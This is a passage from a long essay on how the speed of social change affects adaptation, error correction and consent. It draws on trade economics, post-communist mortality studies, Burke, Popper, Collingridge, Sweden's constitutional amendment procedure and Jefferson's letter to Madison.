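The model assumes that the number of households that can move each year is fixed, however many are waiting. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, assume instead that a fixed share of the remaining workers leaves a disrupted trade each year. Using data on wages and incomes, they estimate this share at 2.7% for American workers in routine jobs exposed to automation and 1.8% for those in industries exposed to Chinese imports. At 2.7%, only about a quarter of the workers have left after ten years.

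They apply this to Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% over two years, starting in 1990. They estimate that 3% of workers in the previously protected industries could move each year, so about 6% would have left by the end of the cuts. In their model, the best policy would still have kept tariffs in 2000 at a quarter of their original level. Cutting tariffs as fast as Colombia did would have been best only if about 20% of workers could move each year.

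The difficulty of adjusting to a change doesn't always justify making the change slowly. Mussa (1984), in *The Adjustment Process and the Timing of Trade Liberalization*, argues that the costs of moving workers and capital are no reason to remove a tariff gradually if people see the right prices and plan sensibly, because they will then choose a sensible pace. Mussa does accept concern for people who lose income in the protected industries as a reason for gradual removal, but adds that some distortions in the economy are reasons to speed up the adjustment. Riker (2021), in *Labor Adjustment and the Staging of Tariff Reductions*, a staff paper of the US International Trade Commission, finds that phasing in tariff cuts can reduce workers' losses.

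Lehr and Restrepo also distinguish between slowing the use of a technology and slowing its development. They recommend temporary taxes on automation and on Chinese imports, which would have started at 5% to 10% and faded over the following decades. But they estimate that slower technological progress would have brought no overall gain, even without such taxes. A small tax mostly discourages firms that were hardly gaining from the new technology anyway, and the government can share out the revenue. Slower progress raises costs for every firm that would have used the technology and brings in no revenue.

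### Privatization and deaths after communism

The economist Joseph Stiglitz, in a foreword to Polanyi's book, applies the argument to Russia in the 1990s, saying that rapid transformation destroys old safety nets before new ones develop. Researchers have tested a version of this claim on death rates, which rose sharply as communism ended. According to IZA World of Labor's *The mortality crisis in transition economies*, men's life expectancy fell in all of Europe's former communist countries. It began to recover in central Europe between 1991 and 1993, but in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus it did not return to its 1989 level until 2013.

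In *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (*Lancet*, 2009), Stuckler, King and McKee compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 in 25 countries (Medical Xpress, 2009) between 1989 and 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatizer if it moved at least a quarter of its large state firms into private hands within two years, using vouchers and giveaways to insiders. After they adjusted for changes in income, the freeing of prices and trade, and other differences, mass privatization was associated with a 12.8% rise in men's death rates (margin of error 7.9% to 17.7%) and a 56% rise in male unemployment. Many state firms had provided health and social care, so workers who lost their jobs could also lose that care.

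Where more than 45% of the population belonged to at least one social organization, the rise was only 3.4%, too small to distinguish from no rise. An instrumentalist would expect this if people with more support cope better with fast change. But the definition of mass privatization combines how much a country sold, how quickly, and by what method, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

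Other economists soon disputed the result. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?*, identified errors in the same data and found no support for the claim after making what they considered more plausible assumptions about how long privatization takes to affect deaths. Earle and Gehlbach (2010) found that the link was not robust to recalculating the measure of mass privatization, allowing a short delay before policies affected deaths, or allowing each country its own trend. They also found no evidence that privatization raised deaths in Russia's regions in the early 1990s.

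The claim that privatization raised deaths by causing unemployment is especially doubtful. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Earle describes a study of nearly every manufacturing firm that Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine inherited from socialism. He and his co-authors compared privatized firms with state firms in the same industry and year, and found no systematic job losses. In Russia, privatization to domestic owners slightly increased employment. Earle allows that privatization could be linked to deaths in some other way.

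The World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* repeats an objection from *The Economist* that Poland went through "shock therapy" without a rise in deaths like Russia's. The objection is weaker than it sounds because shock therapy includes freeing prices and trade, which Stuckler and colleagues had treated separately from privatization.

The best evidence about speed came later, from Russian towns that depended on a single large employer. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) matched ten towns where the main firm sold or gave away at least 90% of its shares within two years with ten where it transferred less than 50% in any two years. Each pair had been similar in 1991 on eight measures, including initial death rate, pollution and health provision. Interviewers then asked residents about the lives and deaths of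 their parents, siblings and partners.

By the end of 1998, 10.6% of the men in the analysis from the fast towns had died, compared with 9.3% of those from the slow towns. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, occupation, drinking, smoking and other differences, men's death rates were 13% higher in the fast towns, with a margin of error from 1% to 26%. Death rates had not differed from 1985 to 1991, before privatization, and they did not differ among relatives who had lived elsewhere for most of the 1990s. The gap persisted from 1999 to 2006, so the slow towns don't seem to have merely postponed the same deaths. Women's death rates were an estimated 18% higher in the fast towns, but the margin of error ran from 3% lower to 43% higher.

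This comparison of towns comes much closer to varying speed alone than the comparison of countries did, but it isn't an experiment. Local officials and managers chose the pace, and their towns may have differed in ways that the matching missed. The data also depend on people's memories of relatives' lives two decades earlier. The political scientist Daniel Treisman blamed the rise in Russian deaths on cheaper vodka, and Azarova and colleagues lacked the town-level alcohol prices needed to rule that out. Privatization may also have done some of its damage by increasing drinking. In *Hazardous alcohol consumption in slow- and fast-privatized Russian industrial towns*, Gugushvili, Azarova and colleagues (2024) studied 30 towns and found that the speed of privatization and the type of local industry helped to explain how much people drank home-made or unregistered alcohol, or substitutes such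 as aftershave. King worked on all three studies, and the town studies use the same survey, so independent researchers have yet to confirm the finding.

It is also unclear whether time to adapt explains the gap. The main firm in these towns had often provided housing, health care and day care, and the councils that took over these services were short of money. Slower privatization may have given the councils time to replace them, in which case people lacked clinics and nurseries more than jobs. But Azarova and colleagues also cite evidence that rapid privatization harmed the firms and reduced the taxes they paid. If this caused the gap, the damage came from selling the firms hastily, and more time to prepare for the sale might not have helped people.

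### Pace and what comes with it

Psychologists who study social change tend to treat speed as one part of a damaging combination. De la Sablonnière requires four features for a change to count as dramatic, and they came up about equally often in the works she reviewed: pace (185 times), a break in institutions (196), a break in everyday norms (195) and a threat to cultural identity (205). By her definitions, a quick change that leaves institutions, norms and identity alone counts as stability. She uses "incremental" for a slow change that still transforms a society profoundly and threatens its members' identity.

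The typology defines dramatic change as fast, so it can't show that speed causes the distress. But it does suggest why speed might do more damage than the backlog model predicts. De la Sablonnière describes a theory that in a working society, about 80% of people follow the norms and support the 20% who are struggling. If a sudden change leaves only 30% or 40% able to do this, too few remain to help the rest. People would then find new livelihoods more slowly as the backlog grew.

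Suppose the 1,000 households are a whole district. While at least 800 of them are settled, 25 a year can find new livelihoods. Below 800, only 10 a year can, because there are fewer neighbours to lend money or pass on news of jobs. The 50-year schedule still produces no backlog. On the five-year schedule, the backlog peaks at about 933 households instead of 875 and clears after about 86 years instead of 40. The figures are invented, but they show how a change that is only somewhat too fast could do lasting harm.

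### When more time doesn't help

Slowing a change below the rate at which people can adjust gains them nothing. Households start their new livelihoods in year 25 on average on the 50-year schedule and in year 20 on the 40-year schedule, and nobody has to wait in either case. If the new livelihoods are better, the slower schedule just postpones them by five years.

Slow change can also prolong harm. If the old livelihood is a mine that ruins the miners' lungs, closing it over 40 years keeps each household there for 20 years on average. Closing it over five years leaves them without work for 17.5 years on average, but most would surely prefer that if the government paid them a decent pension. In trade policy, *Shock Versus Gradualism in Models of Rational Expectations* argues that a gradual tariff cut announced in advance distorts people's decisions about how much to consume and save, and that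 if the cut takes too long, the losses may exceed the eventual gains from free trade. *Firm Restructuring and the Optimal Speed of Trade Reform* (1997), however, argues that gradual reform might be better for longer-term as well as short-term reasons, disputing what it describes as economists' general view that gradual reform suits short-term concerns and sudden reform suits long-term efficiency. The anthropologist Margaret Mead argued that people may find rapid change easier than piecemeal change.

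A slow decline helps only people who use the time to adapt. If nobody announces that a trade is dying, young people will keep entering it. Suppose that ten new households a year take it up during the 50-year decline and later lose their livelihoods too. Then 1,500 households need new livelihoods, or 30 a year, and a backlog of 250 builds up after all. A five-year collapse would draw in at most 50 new households.

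Governments can also speed up adjustment instead of slowing change. Training, cheap housing near new jobs, or help with moving could raise the number of households that find livelihoods each year, and the argument gives no reason to oppose fast change if enough households do. Slowing a change may also reduce the effort people make to adjust, which is why Lehr and Restrepo allow for phasing out their taxes sooner. But some adjustments are hard to speed up. A 55-year-old weaver may not have time to become good at anything else, and training a doctor takes years.

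The argument's greatest limitation, for the question of survival, is that people can adapt to losing their society. Suppose 20 households leave a valley each year for 50 years, and each finds good work in one of several distant cities. No backlog of households waiting for work builds up and nobody goes hungry, but in the end the valley is empty and the children are growing up elsewhere. The households have all adapted successfully, yet it is very hard to say that the valley's society has survived. Evicted villagers who stay together in poverty, keep their feasts and bring up their children in the old ways have adapted badly, but there is a much better case that their society has survived.

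De la Sablonnière opens with the example of Zoia, a Russian engineer living in Soviet Kyrgyzstan, who was 54 when she learned that the Soviet Union had collapsed. She lost her savings but coped, as she always had, and later sold newspapers on a street corner as a second job to make ends meet.

Failure to adapt matters to a civilization's continuity when it stops people from handing anything on. Parents who die or have to leave home for work can't bring up their children, and on Patten's account a culture depends on its members raising the next generation. Only very great harm threatens that. In Azarova and colleagues' fast towns, men died at an unacceptable rate, but nearly nine in ten of those studied were still alive at the end of 1998.

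## Time to notice and correct mistakes

The households that left the valley one by one all adapted well, but some might have stayed if they had seen early on that the valley was emptying. Time may therefore be useful for more than adaptation, because a society that changes slowly can notice a mistake partway through and stop or turn back. This argument also belongs to the instrumental view.

### Burke and Popper on learning by steps

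The politician Edmund Burke made the classic case for slow reform in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). The National Assembly in Paris was remaking the country's legislature, courts, army and finances within months. Burke imagines a defender of the Assembly objecting that careful reform might take many years, and he answers that it ought to. When reform is slow, he argues, "the effect of each step is watched", and the success or failure of one step guides the next. People can also deal with the hidden faults of a promising scheme as they appear.

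Slow reform also lets more people contribute. Burke wrote that every plan he had seen gained from the remarks of people much less able than its leader, and he thought some work needed more minds than one age could supply. People have also already found remedies for many of the faults of old institutions, while a newly designed one has to be right on paper. He mocked the Assembly's plan to cut France into 83 square departments, each eighteen leagues by eighteen, because people had long ago learned to live with the odd boundaries of the old provinces. But the Assembly had given up the squares before Burke published, after deputies from the provinces objected, and had drawn borders that fitted the old ones better. The deputies corrected the mistake in a few months of argument, before the plan took effect.

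The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion while trying to explain the rise of totalitarianism, a central aim of his political writing according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He opposed "utopian engineering", the attempt to redesign a whole society from a blueprint, and recommended "piecemeal engineering" instead. In a passage that Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* quotes, the piecemeal engineer makes small adjustments, compares the results with what he expected, and knows that "we can learn only from our mistakes". *The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 essay, quotes Popper's warning that a blueprint for a whole society needs strong central rule by a few people. He thought such rulers would hear too little criticism to learn where they had gone wrong.

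Popper also warned against reforms so broad that nobody can tell which part caused which effect. If a town replaces *n* customs a year and needs *L* years to see the effects of each, then any of the last *nL* changes could have caused a new problem. If *L* is ten years, the slow town always has ten possible causes to consider, and the fast town has 100. To have only one possible cause at a time, a town would have to replace one custom a decade and take a thousand years to replace them all. Reformers usually have to learn from evidence that is harder to interpret, whether they move quickly or slowly.

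### How much happens before anyone responds

Burke's argument depends on a society's response time, which runs from a change having an effect to the society having noticed it and acted on it. If the response time is *L* and the whole change takes *T*, and the change proceeds evenly, then

share completed before the first correction = *L*/*T*, up to a maximum of 1.

If a civilization takes ten years to notice and correct a mistake, a change that takes 100 years is 10% complete when the first correction comes, while a change that takes eight years has been over for two years.

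| Length of the change | Response time of 1 year | Response time of 10 years | Response time of 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| 25 years | 4% | 40% | 100% |
| 8 years | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Speed matters here only relative to response time. A government that halves its response time, perhaps by collecting better statistics or holding more frequent elections, gains as much protection as one that halves the speed of change. The fast town would need to respond within about five weeks to have replaced only ten customs before its first correction. It could respond that quickly if nobody came to the new market, but not if a new way of bringing up children went wrong, because the results take some 20 years to show. Even the slow town would have replaced 20 customs by then.

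The formula assumes that change comes in small steps. If the slow town replaces 50 customs in one night and the other 50 half a century later, half the change is complete before anyone can learn from it. The formula also assumes that harm shows from the start. The town's people might instead get on well until 60 of the old customs have gone, and then begin to quarrel. With a response time of ten years, the town would have lost 70 customs before it acted, which is better than losing 100 but much worse than the 10% in the table.

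### Steps that people cannot take back

If nobody can undo a step, noticing that it was a mistake can only stop people from taking more steps like it. After a fast change, people may have already taken them all.

Burke wrote that rage can pull down more in half an hour than prudence can build in a hundred years. His main example is the monasteries, whose property the Assembly had taken and whose monks it was turning into pensioners. He saw the monks as large groups of people committed to public purposes and willing to live in poverty, and he argued that no government can create such groups at will. If he was right, a later government could buy back the land and buildings but could not recreate the communities.

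Suppose that people can restore a share *u* of whatever they have lost. The permanent loss is then

(1 − *u*) × *L*/*T*,

with *L*/*T* again no higher than 1. If the slow town has a response time of ten years and can restore nothing, it loses ten customs for good. If the fast town can restore everything, it completes the whole change, regrets it ten years later and gets all 100 customs back. A change that people can reverse may therefore be safer at high speed than an irreversible one at low speed.

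The fast town may also be better at restoring old customs. Ten years after its year of change, most of its adults could still teach them. If the slow town drops the harvest supper in its fifth year and regrets this in its hundredth, only people over 95 will remember one. It would then have to rely on written instructions, which leave out as much as Oakeshott's cookbook does.

### Changes too slow to notice

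So far the response time has been fixed, but it can be longer when change is slower. Burke himself praises slow reform partly because its working is "in some cases almost imperceptible". But people cannot watch the effect of a step they cannot perceive, and Hume observed that they keep calling a thing the same if it changes gradually enough.

Suppose people notice a loss only when it exceeds 5% within ten years. A loss of 0.4% a year comes to 3.9% in a decade, so nobody notices it, even though a third has gone after a century. The fastest steady loss they would miss is about 0.5% a year, which removes 40% in a century. Because nobody responds, the response time is infinite, and making *T* longer gives no protection.

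If people need another five years to stop a loss once they have noticed it, the results are as follows.

| Loss per year | Time until people notice | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | never | 33% after a century, and still rising |
| 1% | 5 years | 10% |
| 5% | 1 year | 26% |
| 20% | under 3 months | 69% |

The safest speed in the table is 1% a year. Faster changes do more damage before people can stop them, but the slowest change does more damage than one over twelve times as fast. The numbers are made up, and a society that kept better watch would have a lower threshold for noticing change. But any society with such a threshold has a speed below which slowing a change further makes it more dangerous.

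### Shifting baselines

In *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995), the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal and measures losses from there. Because the next generation starts from the depleted stocks, each one sees only a modest decline and nobody notices the total loss.

Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) tested the idea in *Rapidly Shifting Environmental Baselines Among Fishers of the Gulf of California*. They interviewed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations, in a region where fish stocks had fallen steeply over about 60 years. The old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the young ones did. On their best days, the old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as the young ones had on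 theirs. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common.

Some of these differences would appear even if no baseline had shifted. Old fishers have had more time to see sites decline, and the best day in a 50-year career will usually beat the best day in a five-year one. Old people may also exaggerate. The most direct support for Pauly is that the young fishers did not know what the old ones remembered, although both lived in the same communities and could have talked about it.

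Photographs record past catches without the exaggeration of memory. In *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys with Historical Photographs* (2009), Loren McClenachan measured the fish in pictures of catches from day trips at Key West between 1956 and 2007. The average fish shrank from about 19.9 kg to 2.3 kg, but customers kept paying about the same for a trip. The steady price is only indirect evidence of whether they noticed the change, since they were also paying for the boat and a day at sea.

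The fish in those photographs lost about a third of their weight every ten years on average, far above the 5% in the example. A person could have seen a loss that fast, but one set of customers replaced another so quickly that hardly anyone was there long enough to compare. By contrast, the sister who came back to the slow town after 60 years had an old picture to compare with the new one.

People can also stop remarking on a change while it continues to hurt them. In *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change*, Moore and colleagues (2019) analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States. People posted less about unusual temperatures after experiencing them repeatedly, and they seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier. But extreme temperatures worsened the mood of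 their posts as much as before. Twitter users are not typical of the population, and people can notice the heat without posting about it. Still, the finding is evidence against assuming that people who have stopped complaining about a change have adapted to it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even people who watch closely may learn too late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can control a technology early on, before they know what harm it will do, but that by the time they know, control has become slow and expensive. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". One of his examples was the car. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have predicted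 the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, people had come to depend on cars.

Slowing a technology's spread would help with only some of these problems. If a material causes an illness 20 years after people first handle it, the first cases will appear 20 years after its introduction however fast it spreads, but a slower spread will have exposed fewer people by then. This follows from the response-time formula. Other effects appear only at a certain scale. If congestion begins when a city has 200,000 cars, but its shops and suburbs already depend on cars at 150,000, then selling cars half as fast postpones both the dependence and the congestion, and people still learn of the problem after they have become dependent.

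*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* denies that this is a true dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, accepts that the tension between knowledge and control is real but argues from later experience that it is less disabling than Collingridge's starkest statement implies. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, such as by burning fuel, which regulators can recognize early. Controls usually lag at first and then catch up. The article cites estimates that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 people in 2004 and, after the government tightened the rules, 13,200 in 2010. It adds that such a lag is tolerable only if no sudden collapse or irreversible damage occurs in the meantime.

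The article also describes successes in which people understood the risks less well but could control them far better. Civil aviation and nuclear power depend on skilled organizations running a fairly small number of standard designs or sites. Engineers build in several layers of protection, and operators learn from what goes wrong elsewhere.

Changes to a society's customs rarely have these advantages. The article finds risks hardest to manage when their causes are newly discovered, when they depend on how people behave in response, or when the technology is broad and hard to define. If a town gives up its Thursday market, the effect depends on whether people find other places to meet. Engineers can't calculate that, and no inspector has the job of reporting that neighbours have stopped talking to each other.

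Collingridge's advice went beyond going slowly. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) complain that many people cite the dilemma without engaging with his answers to it. He wanted societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, to keep several options open, and to limit how dependent they become on any one technology. He also favoured many small units over a few large ones that need specialized and expensive infrastructure. These measures make a change easier to reverse or its failures less damaging, whatever its speed.

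### Checkpoints, records and ways back

A town could apply the same advice to its customs. If it has ten neighbourhoods, each can try ten of the new customs for a year while the others keep the old ones. By the end of the year, the town has tried all 100 new customs and still has all its old ones. This works only for customs that a neighbourhood can keep by itself and whose effects show within a year, so the town could test a new greeting this way but not a new way of bringing up children. Where it works, the town learns more in a year than the drifting town does in a century, because the drifting town never compares anything.

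Legislators sometimes allow time to correct a mistake by making a new law temporary. In 1965 the British Parliament abolished the death penalty for murder, but the act was to lapse in July 1970 unless both Houses voted to keep it. They did so in December 1969. Parliament could have reversed this sudden change by letting the act lapse. Abolition also ended a punishment that could not be undone if the convicted person turned out to be innocent.

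Slow change leaves time for many such checkpoints, but it doesn't create them. The drifting town never stops to reconsider, though it has a century to do so. The town that replaces one custom at each New Year's meeting has a hundred chances, but if each meeting reviews only the past year, it will find 99 of 100 customs still in place every time. To see how much has changed in total, someone has to read out the list from the first meeting. Someone also has to have kept the old recipes, tools and songs in case the town wants them back.

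A society can become slower to notice and correct mistakes as a change goes on, if the change weakens the people or institutions that would do this work, as some writers fear AI will. A town that spends a century closing its newspaper, its archive and finally its town meeting will respond more slowly at the end than at the beginning, and may no longer have a way to decide to go back.

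## Time to consent

A people can adapt well to a change and correct the mistakes it brings, and still complain that nobody asked them. They can't have agreed to something they had no time to hear about, discuss or refuse. On this argument, fast change is bad when it leaves too little time for consent, so speed again matters only through its effects.

### What agreement takes

A people can consent to a transformation only if they know what it involves, have a real alternative and can discuss it with each other. They must also decide by a procedure they accept, and be able to withdraw if the change turns out differently from what they agreed to. Meeting these requirements can take anywhere from an evening to decades, depending on the condition.

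How long it takes to gather information depends on the change. A town can learn the price of a new market hall in a week, but it has to wait about 20 years to judge a new way of raising children, unless another town has tried it first.

People can consent to a change only if an alternative still exists when they decide. A vote to keep the harvest supper means little if the last person who could cook it has died. The way a government bundles its proposals also matters. In November 2026 the Swedish parliament voted on a single package that made abortion a constitutional right and widened the state's powers to revoke citizenship and restrict associations. According to Albeu's *Sweden enshrines the right to abortion in its constitution*, the package passed by 292 votes to 51. The Left Party and the Greens supported the right to abortion but voted against the package because they objected to its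 other parts and couldn't vote on each separately.

If the fast town meets one evening a week and discusses one custom each time, it needs nearly two years to get through all 100, although the vote itself takes a day. Ten committees could prepare the questions at the same time, but people also have to hear what their neighbours think.

Withdrawal usually needs the most time, because a right to turn back is worth little until people have seen what the change is like.

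Every part of consent except withdrawal can happen before the change begins. If the fast town debated for five years and then replaced its customs in one, its people would have consented far more fully than the drifting town's people did in a century. The argument therefore supports long notice more than slow change. It supports slow change only where people learn what they have agreed to by living with the first part of it and can still refuse the rest.

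### Sweden's two votes

Many constitutions impose a delay so that people have time to think. To amend one of Sweden's fundamental laws, the Riksdag, its parliament, must pass the same text twice, with a parliamentary election in between. Proposals must normally reach the chamber at least nine months before that election. According to the Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision*, the aim is to leave time for reflection and make sure people have thought through the consequences. In a 2025 bill, the government added that the election encourages public debate and gives some guarantee that a stable majority of voters accepts the change.

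The rule requires an election but no particular number of months, so the delay varies widely. Karpmyr's *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar* (2026) reports on three amendments that received their second vote on 4 November 2026. Their first votes were in June 2023, May 2024 and October 2025, so the delays ranged from 13 months to nearly three and a half years. The Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026) reports a delay of only 25 weeks for the abortion package, from 20 May to 11 November.

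Teorell, Jonsson Cornell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fundamentala frågor*, a collection of essays on Sweden's constitution, that the election between the two votes both delays change and encourages compromise. If two blocs alternate in power, the governing bloc knows that its rivals may have the majority at the second vote, so it has a strong reason to negotiate with them before the first. As long as the election's outcome is uncertain, the rule works like an unwritten requirement for a large majority. An equally long delay without an election would give everyone time to think, but it would not give the government this reason to compromise.

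The evidence that the rule works is only suggestive. The government reports that most amendments have passed with broad majorities, but it attributes this partly to the parties' shared belief that amendments ought to have broad support, so the record doesn't show how much the delay contributed. The second vote does at least give parties a chance to change their minds. The Local, an English-language news site, reports that the Green Party voted against one proposal at the second vote, although the party had been in the government that first put the proposal to a vote earlier the same year. All the other parties except the Left still voted for it.

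A third of the Riksdag's members can also force a referendum on a pending amendment, held on election day. Nobody has ever used this power, according to Teorell and colleagues. When some members proposed a referendum in October 2025, the proposal got 70 of the 117 votes it needed, the Riksdag reported.

A writer for The Local points out that a government with a bare majority could pass an amendment, call a snap election and, if it won, pass the amendment again. The nine-month requirement makes this harder, though a parliamentary committee can grant exceptions. From April 2027, more than half of all members will have to vote for an amendment the first time and two-thirds the second time. The Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026) records that at least 243 of the 349 members voted for this reform at its second vote, enough to meet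 the new two-thirds requirement. According to a Riksdag committee, the first vote will also normally have to come at least four months before election day. The abortion package would have missed that deadline by a week, since the election was on 13 September.

The reform took more than seven years, from February 2020, when the government appointed a cross-party committee to study the question, until it took effect. The committee alone took three years, though it also studied other questions. The two votes were only 13 months apart, so most of the time for thinking came before the constitutional delay began.

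Ireland requires no intervening election. Its parliament passes an amendment by a simple majority and must then put it to a referendum, so Irish voters decide on the amendment itself. Swedish voters choose a parliament on every issue at once and may hardly hear about pending amendments. Sweden's rule gives people more time and a chance to replace the politicians who will decide, but a Swede who likes a party and dislikes its amendment cannot vote on the amendment separately. Denmark requires both an election and a referendum.

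### Jefferson's 19 years

Delay rules guard against deciding too quickly. Thomas Jefferson, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, was concerned with decisions that outlast the people who made them. Writing from Paris, where the French were drafting a constitution, he asked whether one generation has a right to bind the next.

Jefferson argued that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it and live off its produce but has no say over it after death. If a whole generation were born and died together, its debts and laws would end with it. But people are born and die every day, so he looked for the date by which most of the adults who had made a decision would be dead. He used a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon. In a steady population with those death rates, half of the people aged 21 or over at any moment are dead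 18 years and 8 months later. Jefferson rounded this to 19 years and concluded that no debt, law or constitution could rightly last longer.

Jefferson thought the power of repeal was not enough to protect a new generation from laws it dislikes, because unequal representation, factions and bribery keep the majority from always getting its way. A law that expires unless people renew it puts the effort on those who want to keep it. The British Parliament passed such a law when it first abolished the death penalty for a trial period.

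James Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He feared that a government that came up for renewal so often would lose the respect that age brings, stir up factions and perhaps lapse with nothing to replace it. He thought that if property laws expired, people would struggle violently over new ones, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached. He also argued that people who benefit from improvements made by the dead owe them something in return, and that a debt taken on to repel a conquest also benefits people not yet born.

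Madison's most searching objection concerns consent. Jefferson lets a majority bind everyone for 19 years, but Madison thought that majority rule rests on an agreement that, strictly, everyone must have made. Someone who comes of age the day after a law passes has agreed to nothing. Unless every new adult expressly accepts majority rule, or people unanimously approve every law again whenever somebody comes of age, silence has to count as agreement. Madison accepted that it does where "no positive dissent appears". He still hoped legislators would keep Jefferson's principle in mind, because it might stop them from imposing unjust burdens on their successors.

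Tacit assent is a tolerable assumption for a constitution, which people can read, criticize and campaign against. The assumption is much weaker for the drifting town, where nobody proposed anything. A family that wants the Thursday market to survive can keep shopping there, but it has no motion to oppose and no official to petition, so its silence is little evidence of what it would have agreed to. Its neighbours chose to shop elsewhere, but each agreed only to a change in their own shopping.

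### Changes that outlast the voters

Jefferson's figures can also show how many of the adults who are alive when a change begins will still be alive later. Suppose that, among people who turn 21 together, the same number die every year until the last is dead after *W* years. In a steady population, the adults who will still be alive *t* years from now are as numerous as the people who are now at least *t* years past 21. This gives

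share alive = (1 − *t*/*W*)².

With *W* at 64 years, half are dead after about 18 years and 9 months, which nearly matches Buffon's table. The formula also implies that 21-year-olds live another 32 years on average, close to the 32.6 implied by Jefferson's other figures.

People now live much longer. If everyone lived to 82, roughly the life expectancy in a rich country, and each age group were the same size, the share alive would be 1 − *t*/61.

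| Years from now | With Buffon's death rates | If everyone lives to 82 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 84% |
| 25 | 37% | 59% |
| 50 | 5% | 18% |

The last figure is a little low, because some people live past 82. On the modern assumption, half of today's adults will be dead in about 30 years, so Jefferson's reasoning would now allow laws to last about 30 years instead of 19. Like the limit based on upbringing, this is a limit on relative speed, but it sets a maximum time rather than a minimum.

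In the slow town, fewer than one in five of the adults who vote on the 50th custom were old enough to vote on the first, and none of those who vote on the 100th were even adults then. The first voters could approve a plan for the whole century, but none of them would see it completed, and on Jefferson's view they had no right to decide for those who would. The last voters live with the whole result but decide only on the last custom. So when a change takes longer than a lifetime, nobody can vote on all of it and then live through it.

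Voting on one piece at a time can also lead to a result that nobody wants. Suppose the town has three streets of equal size, and the residents of each love a different custom that the whole town pays for. Dropping a custom lowers well-being by 5 units on the street that loves it and raises it by 1 unit on each of the other two. The residents of those two streets outvote the third each time, and when all three customs have gone, every street has lost 5 units and gained 2. If the town had voted on dropping all three at once, everyone would have voted against it. This could happen in a single evening, so the problem comes from the separate votes, not from slowness. But people can guard against it by voting on the whole change first only if they will live through all of it, and nobody will when the change takes a century.

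Slowness also changes who is asked to consent. Suppose 60% of adults oppose a change that will take 50 years. The government doesn't need to persuade them, because about four in five will be dead by then, and younger voters will have grown up with the change half made. The young may sincerely approve, but the change itself will have helped form their opinion. The fast town's voters, by contrast, all knew the old customs well when they chose to give them up.

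Delaying change can also deny people consent, since those who never accepted a law and want to be rid of it must live under it for longer.

### Legitimacy and continuity

If people had no time to consent to a change, they were wronged and the change is not legitimate. Whether their society survived is a separate question, because a society can survive an illegitimate change.

Suppose the 5,000 people of an island spend ten years deciding whether to dissolve their society. They visit the countries where they might live, and anyone who prefers to stay will get the money to do so. Everyone votes to leave. They divide the common fund and settle in 20 countries, where their children grow up speaking other languages. The island's society has ended even though nobody can complain about how its people decided, so consent is not enough for continuity.

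Suppose a large state conquers a mountain kingdom over 60 years. It takes over the border posts, then the courts, the army and finally the taxes, never taking enough at once to provoke a revolt. Nobody in the kingdom agreed to any of it, so the conquest is illegitimate. But the people keep their language, feasts and farms and still teach their own children, so their culture survives. Patten argued that French-speaking Quebec's culture likewise survived after 1759.

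Someone could object that the kingdom ended when it stopped governing itself, which seems true of the kingdom as a state. But if its people had voted freely to join their neighbour on the same terms, they would have given up the same courts, army and taxes, and the state would still have ended. A free vote would have changed the union's legitimacy, but not which institutions survived. The state therefore ended because it lost its institutions, whether or not anyone consented.

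In his letter, Jefferson conflates continuity with authority when he compares successive generations to independent countries, which have no authority over each other and only natural law to settle their disputes. If the comparison were about continuity, it would imply that every country ends about every 19 years. It is far more plausible as a claim about authority, because grown-up children owe their parents no obedience but still continue the family.

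Consent may help a society survive, because a people that decides on a change has some hand in producing what comes next. To test this, suppose the fast town's people vote in their old town meeting, which then runs the change. In another version, they answer a postal ballot from a foreign polling firm, which then runs the change. They are equally well informed and unanimous in both versions. If the town seems to survive better in the first, consent can't explain the difference, because both versions have it. The more likely explanation is that the town meeting is a direct connection to the old town, and using it helps keep it alive.

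An impatient mayor could order a change without a vote at the town meeting. That would wrong the townspeople, but it would weaken the town's link to its past only if the town then stopped holding meetings.

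## Fast chosen changes and slow unchosen ones in history

Real societies can't be set up like thought experiments, but history includes some fast changes that people chose and some slow ones that they did not. Quebec's Quiet Revolution was fast and largely the work of Quebecers, whereas the English enclosures took generations and few of the evicted villagers had agreed to them. Four other cases can be studied in more detail. Islanders off New Guinea reorganized their villages within a few years of the Second World War, and Turkey changed its alphabet in 1928. Most Irish families gave up the Irish language over about a century. In British Columbia, some Indigenous communities have regained control of their affairs after the Canadian government tried to destroy their cultures.

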